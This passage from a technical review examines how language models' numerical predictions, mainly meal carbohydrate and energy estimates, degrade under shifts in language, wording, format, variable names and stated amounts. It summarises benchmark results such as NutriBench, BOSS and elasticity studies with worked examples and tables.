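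### Separating language from content

When the language and the inputs change together, a paired design can separate their effects. Researchers collect the new inputs in both languages and measure three errors:

total gap = (new inputs in the new language − the same inputs in English) + (new inputs in English − old inputs in English)

The first bracket is the paired gap. Both versions describe the same meals, so differences in difficulty between the old and new meals don't affect it. Suppose a model's MAE is 10 grams on old meals in English, 22 on new meals in English and 27 on those new meals in Spanish. The total gap is 17 grams, of which 5 come from the language and 12 from the meals. Dhaliwal and colleagues measured a paired gap of this kind when they compared English and non-English descriptions.

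The split can depend on the order of the steps. If the old meals had an MAE of 13 grams in Spanish, switching language first would attribute 3 grams to language and 14 to the meals. The order could matter because the Spanish names of the new dishes are especially unfamiliar. Researchers usually lack the old inputs in the new language, so they can't check whether the order changes the split.

A model can have a paired gap of zero and still give different answers in different languages. If its English estimate is 10 grams too high and its Spanish estimate is 10 grams too low, both errors are 10 grams and the gap is zero, but the answers differ by 20 grams. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the average distance between the two predictions. The pairs must also pass the same-number test, or the gap will include the effect of missing or changed information.

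### Separating input shift from relation shift

A model can do worse because difficult texts have become more common or because familiar texts now correspond to different numbers. Suppose a model misses by 5 grams on sandwiches and 15 on stews. Sandwiches make up 80% of meals in the old country and 20% in the new one. The same stew descriptions also refer to larger portions in the new country, so the error on stews rises to 20 grams.

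- Old MAE: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7
- Old errors with the new mix of meals: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13
- New MAE: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17

The change in inputs adds 6 grams to the error, and the change in the relation between text and number adds 4. This calculation needs an error measured on the old data for every kind of new text, and no such error exists for a dish that never appeared in the old data.

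Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common in both collections. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and give the most weight to examples that could plausibly have come from the other collection. The drop then splits into three parts:

1. the change in error from old inputs to shared inputs, under the old relation;
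2. the change in error on shared inputs when the new relation replaces the old one;
3. the change in error from shared inputs to new inputs, under the new relation.

Parts 1 and 3 measure input shift, and part 2 measures relation shift. These measurements can help in choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to relation shift, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, the main cause of the drop was unfamiliar inputs. Training on data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

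The method requires true answers from both collections and enough overlap between them. English and Spanish descriptions share almost no text, so a paired design suits a change of language better. Researchers can replace the text with a summary, such as a list of foods and weights, but the split between input shift and relation shift then depends on the summary. Cai and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to represent old and new satellite images similarly. The part due to input shift shrank, but the part due to relation shift grew, and the network was no more accurate on the new images.

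An average can also hide a large drop for a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Some patients might account for nearly all of that two-point difference. The paper's method tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size. For meal descriptions, such a group might be people who eat mostly regional dishes.

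### Whether the best model stays the best

Users often choose the model with the lowest error on familiar data. That model is still the best choice after a shift if the models keep the same ranking by error, even when all of them get worse.

BOSS, the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests this on five language tasks. Each has one dataset for training and three shifted ones. They chose training sets that were large and varied, and shifted sets that had different sources, low embedding similarity and large drops in score. They then varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of adjustable parameters, and found several patterns:

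- In sentiment analysis, finding names and most tests of toxic comments, scores on familiar and shifted data rose together in a straight line, though more slowly on shifted data.
- In question answering, shifted scores rose slowly at first and then quickly.
- In judging whether one sentence follows from another, shifted scores mostly fell before they rose.
- On toxic comments altered to fool a model, shifted scores fell as familiar scores rose.

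The ranking of model types also changed between datasets. A small fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Amazon reviews, 90.9% to 87.8%, but lost to it on DynaSent, 47.4% to 77.2%. Yuan and colleagues warn that the larger models may have seen the shifted datasets in pretraining. BOSS is also a poor guide to the size of a typical drop, because its datasets were chosen for their large drops. It is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are several generations old and none of its tasks involves predicting a number on a continuous scale.

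The results of Dhaliwal and colleagues allow a small test on regression. They compared an untuned model with four tuned versions, one from SFT and three from RL with different rewards. The table gives the rank correlation between MAE on familiar data and MAE on shifted data:

| Task and model size | All five versions | Four tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, 4 billion parameters | 0.4 | −0.2 |
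| Meals, 8 billion parameters | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Prices, 4 billion parameters | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Prices, 8 billion parameters | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The untuned model came last every time, so results on familiar data identified the worst choice. They were a poor guide to the best choice because SFT had the lowest error on familiar data in all four rows but stayed first in only one after the shift.

Rankings of four or five versions can easily change by chance. Dhaliwal and colleagues also varied the width of their bell-shaped reward from 8 to 12 grams, and the MAE on familiar meals moved irregularly between 11.72 and 15.92 grams. That range is wider than most of the differences between the tuned versions.

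The two sets of results are compatible. BOSS compares models that range from barely trained to fully trained, and a large difference in quality usually remains after a shift. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also found that a model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar text better than geometric properties of its internal representations did. Tuned versions of one model are much closer in quality, so small effects of the shift can change their ranking, just as a narrow range of true values lowers a correlation. The strongest models of late 2026 may also perform similarly on familiar data, but none of these tests includes them. Someone choosing between them for a new domain would need to compare them on a sample from that domain.

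## Changes of wording, format and stated amount within one language

Rewording a meal description usually leaves the right answer unchanged, while editing "50 g" to "100 g" doubles it. A model can fail by changing its prediction after an edit that shouldn't affect it, or by changing it too little when the right answer has changed. Controlled experiments can tell these failures apart because researchers make one edit at a time and know beforehand how the answer should change.

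### Names, order and format in rows of numbers

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, made up their own data, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. Each row has ten input numbers and a target:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + noise

The ten coefficients were drawn at random between 0 and 1 and then kept fixed. The inputs followed either a bell curve or an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A program turned each row into a sentence that named the variables, X0 to X9, and gave their values.

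GPT-4o-mini saw 10, 20 or 500 solved rows in its prompt, or learned from 4,000 rows through SFT. It then predicted the target for 1,000 new rows:

| Method | MAE, bell-curve inputs | MAE, exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 rows in the prompt | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 rows in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 rows in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.78 |
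| GPT-4o-mini, SFT on 4,000 rows | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression on 4,000 rows | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The noise alone causes an average error of about 0.08, so linear regression did as well as any method could. The prompted model did much worse even before anyone changed the wording. Regression had more rows to learn from, but 500 rows are plenty for estimating ten coefficients. TabPFN, a network built to predict from tables, reached 0.10 with 500 rows of the exponential data.

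Liu and colleagues then made five changes that should not affect the answer:

- They renamed the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on.
- They shuffled the columns, in the same way for every row.
- They rounded each input from 15 digits after the decimal point to 10.
- They replaced the sentences with JSON, a data format that pairs each name with its value.
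- They reversed the order of the example rows. For SFT, they changed the random seed that sets the order of the training rows.

They measured the effect of each change on the error:

sensitivity = |MAE before − MAE after| / MAE before × 100%

With bell-curve inputs, GPT-4o-mini had these sensitivities:

| Change | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26% | 28% | 29% | 2% |
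| Column order | 3% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Digits | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Format | 6% | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Row order | 34% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

The largest change in error was 82%, which came from renaming the variables when the inputs were exponential and the prompt held ten rows. The formula doesn't show whether the error rose or fell, but it almost certainly rose, since a fall would mean an MAE of 0.16 from ten examples. A rise of 82% takes the MAE from 0.87 to 1.59, which is no better than guessing the mean.

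SFT reduced the effect of renaming to about 2%, but switching the format to JSON still changed the model's error by 24%. The percentages for the fine-tuned and prompted models are relative to very different original errors. For the fine-tuned model, 24% is a change of 0.03 in MAE, while 82% for the prompted model is a change of 0.72. Even after the switch to JSON, the fine-tuned model was far more accurate than the prompted one.

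The formula can also give a small figure when individual predictions are unstable. With 20 rows in the prompt, shuffling the columns changed the MAE by only 0.08%, but individual predictions moved significantly more than when Liu and colleagues ran the same prompt twice. Some predictions got better and others got worse, so the average error barely changed. Every percentage for GPT-4o-mini also comes from one set of data, so a different ten rows might have given a much smaller figure than 82%, or a larger one.

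By comparison, reordering rows or columns changed the error of a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, by at most 0.15%. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order did not reliably help. With exponential inputs, it cut the effect of reversing the examples from 69% to 44% for ten rows, but raised it from 2% to 6% for 500.

Llama-3-8B was much less sensitive to names, so 82% is not typical even among small models. Renaming the variables changed its error by 2.8% with 10 rows and 0.8% with 20, while reordering the rows or columns changed it by up to about 10%.

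Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama-3-8B's attention scores. A model produces each token by combining information from earlier tokens, and the attention scores set how much each one contributes. The researchers added up the attention from the predicted number to each example row. Rows at the beginning and end of the list got more than those in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. Within a row, the names and values at either end also got more. The U-shape remained when they shuffled the columns, so it depends on position rather than on particular variables, and moving a row or column to the edge can increase its influence.

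Uneven attention is a plausible explanation for sensitivity to order, although the researchers did not test whether evening it out makes the predictions stable. It explains less about the effects of renaming or JSON. The attention measurements also come from Llama-3-8B, whereas the largest changes in error occurred in GPT-4o-mini, whose attention scores are not public.

The order of examples or items in a prompt still matters in newer models, at least when the answer is a label. *Order Matters* (2025) found that replacing the examples in a prompt changed scores only about 14% more than reordering them. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was the most sensitive of the smaller models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items at once and put those with the most common label first, in the middle or last. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best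 and worst of these arrangements, which are more extreme than ordinary shuffling.

### When a name carries information

Liu and colleagues call variable names completely irrelevant to the task. This is true of "X0" and "First_Variable", which give no information about the quantity, but replacing a name like "income" with "X0" removes information and so fails the same-number test.

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much real variable names help models predict numbers in tables. They used 20 tables from nine scientific fields, with targets such as soil strength and the number of daily bike-share trips. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, saw up to 100 example rows and predicted the target for new rows, with extended reasoning switched off. The prompt gave either the correct variable names or only the values.

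The measure was R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared errors when always guessing the mean)

A perfect model scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The last row of the table combines the three best conventional methods, one of them TabPFN. Each figure is a median:

| | No examples | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, values only | −13.4 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
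| Language models, correct names | −0.34 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Conventional methods | | −0.08 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

When Ma and colleagues compared runs on the same data, correct column names raised R² by 0.299 with five examples and by 0.030 with 100. Names help most when a model can't learn much from the examples alone. If a column is labelled as the depth of a beam, a model can infer roughly how it should affect the beam's strength, but it can also infer this from 100 rows without the label.

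Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of this gain. With five examples, shuffled names raised R² by only 0.097 over no names, and most of that came from the target's name, which was still correct. Names from an unrelated field gave no gain. The models were therefore using the match between a name and its values, not just benefiting from a more natural-looking prompt.

About a third of the gain from names depended on the size of the numbers. When the researchers multiplied each column by a hidden factor, such as 10 or 0.1, the gain fell by 0.094. A name evidently helps a model partly by indicating how large such values usually are.

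The two experiments are compatible. A prediction should change when real information is removed or falsified, but not when one uninformative label replaces another, so the change in GPT-4o-mini's predictions in the second case is a fault. Ma and colleagues did not test uninformative labels, so their results don't show whether newer models still have this fault. They also tried a second layout, with the feature names in a separate list instead of next to the values, and the names helped almost as much as in the first layout (0.305 against 0.334). This is weak evidence that layout matters less to newer models.

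They also tested what happens when names and examples conflict. One task was to predict how far a loaded beam bends. For a rectangular beam, doubling the depth cuts the bending to an eighth, while doubling the width only halves it. In every example the depth equalled the width, so a model could not tell from the numbers which column was which. The test cases had unequal values. Across 25 such tasks, swapping the two column names shifted the predictions towards the swapped roles in 92.1% of 2,500 comparisons.

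Next, they replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. Most of the models behaved roughly as if they were weighing two hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

P(names are right after k contradicting examples) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

Here a is the strength of the initial belief in the names, and b is the weight of each contradicting example. With invented values of a = 3 and b = 1, the probability starts at 95%, falls to 50% after three contradicting examples and reaches 12% after five. The strength of the initial belief varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means the names had no influence and 1 means the examples had none, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04.

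Relying heavily on names helps a model when the names are right, but it slows adaptation to a relation shift. If "tortilla" means an omelette in the new data, a model like Gemini 3 Flash may need many corrected examples before it stops estimating values for a flatbread. In the soil-strength task, predictions still followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

### Stated amounts and elasticity

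Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, tested whether models change their answers enough when the stated weight of a food changes. In the experiments on names and order, by contrast, a good model often had to keep its answer steady. They drew 168 solid foods at random from a US food database and asked seven open models for the energy in nine stated weights of each, from a quarter of the usual amount to four times it. The usual amount is the weight that the US dietary survey assumes when a person doesn't report one.

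The right answer is proportional to the weight. Elasticity measures how closely a model's estimates follow this rule:

estimate = constant × weight^elasticity

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the weight of the food doubles the model's energy estimate. At 0, the weight has no effect on the estimate. At 0.7, doubling the weight multiplies the estimate by 2^0.7, or about 1.62.

Take a food with 200 kilocalories per 100 grams and a usual amount of 100 grams. A model with an elasticity of 0.7 that is exactly right at the usual amount would give these estimates:

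| Stated weight (g) | True energy (kcal) | Estimate (kcal) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 76 | +52% |
| 50 | 100 | 123 | +23% |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 200 | 400 | 325 | −19% |
| 400 | 800 | 528 | −34% |

The constant absorbs any percentage error that is the same at every weight. If a model uses 240 kilocalories per 100 grams for a food that has 200, its estimates are 20% too high at every weight, but their elasticity can still be 1.

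All seven models had elasticities below 1. The last three columns of the table show the average ratio of estimated to true energy at three of the weights:

| Model | Elasticity | Quarter of usual amount | Usual amount | Four times usual amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.979 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.978 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.954 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
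| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.709 | 1.47 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.694 | 1.68 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | 0.692 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.548 | 2.30 | 1.03 | 0.66 |

When the stated portion was a quarter of the usual amount, four models overestimated by 47% to 130%, and when it was four times the usual amount, they underestimated by 20% to 34%. At the usual amount, their estimates were 2% to 10% too high on average, so a benchmark of ordinary portions would hardly reveal these errors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did much worse than three smaller models, so size did not prevent the problem.

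The models nearly always restated the weight correctly in their answers, so they had not misread it. They also had most of the facts they needed but did not apply them. When Riccio and colleagues asked for the energy per 100 grams, the four models with low elasticities had typical errors of 11% to 21%, compared with 9% to 15% for the other three.

The repair follows from this. A program asks the model for the energy per 100 grams, in a prompt that contains no weight, and then does the multiplication itself:

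energy = (energy per 100 g / 100) × weight in grams

If the model answers 190 for the invented food, the program returns 47.5 kilocalories for 25 grams and 760 for 400 grams. Both are 5% too low, instead of 52% too high and 34% too low. In the four models with low elasticities, the typical estimate at the smallest and largest weights was off by a factor of 1.47 to 2.43 before the repair and 1.20 to 1.38 after it.

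The repair does not help every model. It made Qwen3.5-35B's estimates slightly worse, because that model already scaled almost correctly but its figures per 100 grams were about 9% too low. Putting the correct energy per 100 grams in the prompt and leaving the multiplication to the model raised the elasticity of Mistral-Small, Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 to at least 0.97. Llama-3.1-8B often returned the figure per 100 grams as its answer, whatever the weight, much as GPT-4o-mini did with the pizza lunch.

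The wording of the prompt also affected how strongly the models' estimates responded to the stated amount. The main prompt cast the model as the estimator in a food-logging app and required a structured answer with the weight and energy of each component. When the researchers just asked how many kilocalories were in a given weight of a food, elasticity fell in five of the seven models. Phi-4 dropped from 0.692 to 0.294, and Qwen3.5-35B from 0.979 to 0.696. Only gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before giving a number, stayed above 0.95 with both prompts. Asking the four weakest models to think step by step brought their elasticities to between 0.92 and 1.04, measured at three of the weights.

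Riccio and colleagues measured energy, not carbohydrate, but the arithmetic is the same, so the errors are probably similar. Such errors in carbohydrate estimates would lead a person with diabetes to take too much insulin for a small weighed portion and too little for a large one. The researchers did not test meals with several foods or the hosted commercial models that many food apps use. Results were weakest for mixed dishes and vegetables, so full meals may be harder still.

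### A pull towards typical values

The estimates behave like a compromise between two numbers. One is the value that the model would get by multiplying its own energy per 100 grams by the stated weight. The other is a remembered value, such as the energy of a typical serving:

estimate = computed value^w × typical value^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight on the computed value, from 0 to 1. Doubling the stated amount doubles the computed value but doesn't change the typical value, so the estimate is multiplied by 2^w. In this formula, the elasticity is w. For 400 grams of the invented food, 800^0.7 × 200^0.3 gives the 528 kilocalories in the table.

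A low elasticity could also arise if a model computed the answer on some attempts and recalled a typical one on others. To check, Riccio and colleagues examined the probability each model assigned to every possible answer. In the four models with low elasticities, the middle of the distribution lay between the computed and remembered values in 74% to 81% of cases, and the probability rarely split between the two. Averaging many answers would therefore not remove the error, because the whole distribution has shifted. The regression-aware methods that average over a grid of candidates would not remove it either, unless further training changes the distribution.

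A similar pull appears in other tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that training on next-word prediction favours answers that are common in text. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When they changed the formula to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also counted 29 letters as 30, a number that occurs more often in text. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these examples show a preference for familiar calculations and numbers rather than for average quantities.

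*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave models a stock-ordering problem in which the best order depends on the profit margin. The models' orders stayed near the average demand of 150 units even when the best order was 225. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models for physical quantities in videos. In one example, they multiplied every distance in the prompt by 20, which should have multiplied the answer by 20. A 3-billion-parameter model's new answer was 0.98 times its original one.

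Models that rate texts also tend to avoid the ends of the scale, according to earlier work reviewed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). Not all models do this. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), a Qwen model's ratings of videos clustered near the midpoint, but a Gemini model's were mostly too low, averaging 2.66, compared with 3.51 for people.

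If the pull is general, it could cause errors in any unfamiliar domain. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared domains. Suppose a model has learned from kitchen appliances, where a typical price is 40 dollars, and has to price an electronic product worth 160 dollars. If the product is familiar and the model puts a weight of 0.9 on what the description implies, it predicts 139 dollars. If the product is unfamiliar and the weight falls to 0.5, it predicts 80 dollars, half the true price. The error grows with the gap between the typical prices in the two domains, and the model would underestimate the prices of most of the new products.

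Some evidence fits this account. Ma and colleagues found that prior knowledge mattered most when examples were scarce, and that it helped partly by indicating the usual size of the numbers. Other evidence counts against the assumption that w falls when a model has less knowledge. Mistral-Small had slightly better knowledge of the energy content of foods than Qwen3.5-35B but a much lower elasticity.

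A pull towards typical values can reduce error when a text is vague, because the guess with the smallest expected squared error is often closer to the average than the true value is. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) describes how people rely more on their expectations when they judge lengths and durations from a noisy signal. This strategy causes errors when the expectations come from the wrong domain or when the text states the exact amount.

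Any sensible method that works from incomplete descriptions will estimate too high for cheap products and too low for expensive ones, so this pattern would not prove that a model is making a mistake. A convincing test needs an edit with a known effect, such as doubling a weight, made in both a familiar and an unfamiliar domain.

### Rewording, spelling and dialect

Most tests of ordinary rewording use ratings, such as a 1-to-5 essay score, instead of physical quantities or prices. They often measure how much a score changes without comparing it with a true value. None of them covers the strongest models of late 2026.

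Spelling mistakes seem to do little harm to capable models. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests a system that scores students' short written answers from 1 to 5 for skills such as teamwork. GPT-5-series models extract features from each answer, and a regression turns these into a score. The researchers changed, deleted or inserted random characters in 545 answers. The average score fell from 3.11 for the originals to 2.98 with errors in 30% of the characters, and to 2.24 with errors in 40%, which leaves the text close to unreadable.

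They also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language while keeping the meaning. The average score rose from 2.89 for text at a third-grade reading level to 3.22 at a thirteenth-grade level. The rise was steady but small for a ten-grade difference, and some of it may come from details that the simplest versions left out. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Their figures are averages over all the answers, which could stay level even if individual scores moved in opposite directions.

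The scale that a prompt asks for can affect a model's scores more than the spelling of the text does. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five small or low-cost models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They used 16 scales, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5 or any value from −10 to 10, and converted every score to a range from 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average, which is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. About 20% of texts moved from one third of the range (low, middle or high) to another.

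Some of this movement is unavoidable rounding, because a model that would give a text 0.7 on a fine scale has to choose the equivalent of 0.5 or 1 on a scale with three whole numbers. Detailed scoring instructions did not reduce the movement, although more reasoning could reduce it in the open models. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a prompt and reversed its 5-point scale at the same time. After conversion back to the original direction, the new scores differed from the original ones by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news. The effect of the new wording can't be separated from that of the reversed scale.

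Paraphrase tests on questions with right and wrong answers have found much larger effects. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded the problems in three benchmarks and tested eight models. On average, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one phrasing was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every phrasing. One model with a reported score of 93.4% solved only 38.2% of problems in every phrasing.

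This gap overstates the effect of wording, because it widens with each added phrasing. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each of ten equally hard versions, and its errors were random and independent, it would solve at least one almost always but all ten only 35% of the time, a gap of about 65 points. For a numerical task, the average distance between the predictions for two phrasings is more informative, particularly when compared with the distance between two runs of the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used that comparison to rule out randomness.

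Models can also react too little to a change of wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded scenarios in ways that altered their meaning and asked for new ratings. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, while those of four language models moved by 0.42 to 1.25. A robustness test based only on score stability would have ranked GPT-4 first of the four, even though its response was the furthest from the human one.

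The evidence on dialect is mixed. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of tweets on personal traits from 1 to 5. Writers of tweets in African American Vernacular English got low scores for positive traits and high scores for negative traits more often than writers of tweets in Standard American English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) studied ten reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, they gave higher scores to word fragments found only in a dialect than to fragments found only in the standard variety. Scores for isolated fragments may be poor predictors of scores for whole texts.

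Neither result shows how dialect affects numerical error. A writer's personality has no agreed true score, so a difference in predicted scores between dialects shows bias but not how wrong the predictions are. To measure that error, researchers would need to have speakers of different dialects describe meals of known content and compare the errors in grams.

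## Changes of language

Tests of nutrition estimates in other languages use meals from national dietary surveys, in which interviewers ask people what they ate and how much. Language models wrote most of the meal descriptions. In most tests the meals change along with the language, but a paired comparison with two small Qwen-3 models separates the effect of the language from that of the meals.

### Countries and meals in NutriBench

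NutriBench, the benchmark of carbohydrate estimates, combines two collections of survey records. In What We Eat in America, a US government survey, people recall on two occasions everything they ate over 24 hours. GIFT, a platform run by two United Nations agencies, holds similar surveys from many countries, and Hua and colleagues took meals from ten of those countries. They treated foods as one meal if the same person ate them at the same sitting.

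| Country | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| United States | 11,064 |
| Mexico | 181 |
| Italy | 141 |
| Nigeria | 124 |
| Peru | 93 |
| Philippines | 84 |
| Argentina | 70 |
| Sri Lanka | 34 |
| Bulgaria | 26 |
| Ethiopia | 22 |
| India | 18 |

The United States accounts for 93% of the descriptions. The American descriptions cover 5,532 meals, each described once in household measures such as cups and once in grams. The overall benchmark score therefore depends almost entirely on American meals. A model that got every meal from the other ten countries wrong would lose at most 6.7 percentage points.

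Every description is in English, including those of Ethiopian and Peruvian meals. Where possible, Hua and colleagues used a US food database to convert the recorded grams into household measures. The meals from the ten countries therefore test how models handle unfamiliar food, but not an unfamiliar language. GPT-4o's MAE ranged from 2.20 grams on Nigerian meals to 15.12 on Sri Lankan ones, compared with 8.61 on the whole benchmark. Meal size probably explains much of this range, since countries with more carbohydrate per meal generally had larger errors. Sri Lanka also contributed only 34 meals, so a few bad estimates could have raised its MAE.

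GPT-4o's estimates were within 7.5 grams for 66.8% of meals, which Riccio and colleagues still cite as the best score on NutriBench. The largest Llama 3.1 was the best open model in the original tests, scoring 59.89% with food-database entries and step-by-step working. Tuning on 600,000 descriptions of foods from the US database raised the score of Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, from 45.61% to 61.71%. Its MAE fell to 9.57 grams, within a gram of GPT-4o's.

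Hua and colleagues also simulated how such estimates would affect blood glucose. Twenty virtual patients with type 1 diabetes ate 70 of the meals and took insulin according to estimates from GPT-4o or one of three nutritionists. Their glucose was below the safe range 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o's estimates and 6.8% to 8.8% of the time with the nutritionists' estimates. The meals were all American, so this result is not evidence that GPT-4o's estimates would be safe for other cuisines or languages.

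A second version of NutriBench, which Hua and colleagues released in April 2025, covers 24 countries and has more varied descriptions. Other recent tests of nutrition estimates also use only English. *LLMs for energy and macronutrients estimation using only text data* (Carrillo-Larco, 2025), for example, used lists of foods that American adolescents recalled eating.

In FoodBench-QA, a 2026 contest, systems estimate the fat, protein, saturated fat and sugar in 100 grams of a recipe from its list of ingredients. An answer is correct if it falls within the tolerances of EU food-labelling rules. In *CGU-ILALab at FoodBench-QA 2026* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 54% of recipes for fat and 67% for protein when given two solved examples. A simple regression on word and character frequencies, trained on 11,609 recipes from the same source, reached 65%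 for protein. The regression relies on ingredient names that appeared in its training data, so it would have almost no usable information if the same list were in Amharic.

### Five languages and ten versions of a model

Dhaliwal and colleagues tuned their models on English meal descriptions and tested them on 100 descriptions each in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic. The meals came from GIFT, and GPT-4o-mini again wrote the descriptions. People who checked the original NutriBench descriptions found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes left out a food or an amount, such as writing "a medium crust pepperoni pizza" when the person had eaten one piece. Dhaliwal and colleagues describe no such check for the five languages.

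Some of the descriptions contain words that could mislead a model that handles the language poorly. A Portuguese one lists wholemeal bread, margarine, sweetener and "duas vitaminas de 300g cada" (two *vitaminas* of 300g each). In Brazil a *vitamina* is a drink of fruit blended with milk, and the two drinks account for most of the meal's 119 grams of carbohydrate. A model that interpreted them as vitamin supplements would miss nearly all of the carbohydrate in them. A Tagalog description includes 40 grams of *gabi*, which means taro here but is also the ordinary word for night.

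Other descriptions borrow from English. One in Tagalog uses "boiled" and "white rice", as a Filipino speaker might. One in Amharic spells out the English words "corn bread" and "stew" in Amharic script, which could be harder to read than the usual Amharic names. Descriptions by real speakers might therefore give different results.

The prompt's instructions were to work step by step in the language of the description, but its three worked examples were in English. When a description gave no amount, the models were to assume a standard serving, such as one from US guidelines. This rule suits American meals better than Ethiopian ones, which could matter often because many of the descriptions were deliberately written without exact grams.

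The table gives the MAE in grams for the untuned model, SFT and the three RL versions, where "pass/fail" is the reward with the 7.5-gram cutoff.

| Version | 4 billion parameters, English | Five languages | 8 billion parameters, English | Five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.07 | 35.69 | 15.76 | 29.83 |
| SFT | 10.23 | 30.02 | 9.77 | 25.39 |
| RL, pass/fail reward | 14.92 | 27.24 | 12.72 | 23.92 |
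| RL, linear reward | 11.12 | 23.69 | 11.91 | 21.57 |
| RL, bell-shaped reward | 11.72 | 24.32 | 10.42 | 24.61 |

The errors became 1.8 to 2.9 times as large. SFT gave the lowest error in English at both sizes, but all the RL versions did better than SFT in the five languages. Every kind of tuning still helped, and even the SFT models had errors 4 to 6 grams smaller than the untuned ones.

All these figures come from a prompt that asks only for an estimate. Dhaliwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for a confidence score in the same reply, and their main tables give whichever error was lower. For the untuned 4-billion-parameter model, the five-language error was 32.47 grams with the confidence prompt and 35.69 grams without it. Mixing results from the two prompts would understate how much the change of language raised this model's error and how much SFT still reduced it. SFT reduced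 the error by 5.67 grams when the tuned and untuned models both used the estimate-only prompt.

### How much of the rise comes from the language

The part of each rise due to language is the gap between the results for English and non-English descriptions of the same meals. The rest came with the new meals and their records.

| Version | Total rise (g) | Language (g) | Meals and records (g) | Share due to language |
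|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Untuned | 17.62 | 10.25 | 7.37 | 58% |
| SFT | 19.79 | 7.27 | 12.52 | 37% |
| RL, pass/fail reward | 12.32 | 5.05 | 7.27 | 41% |
| RL, linear reward | 12.57 | 3.44 | 9.13 | 27% |
| RL, bell-shaped reward | 12.60 | 3.91 | 8.69 | 31% |
| **8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Untuned | 14.07 | 3.30 | 10.77 | 23% |
| SFT | 15.62 | 5.40 | 10.22 | 35% |
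| RL, pass/fail reward | 11.20 | 1.71 | 9.49 | 15% |
| RL, linear reward | 9.66 | 1.94 | 7.72 | 20% |
| RL, bell-shaped reward | 14.19 | 1.90 | 12.29 | 13% |

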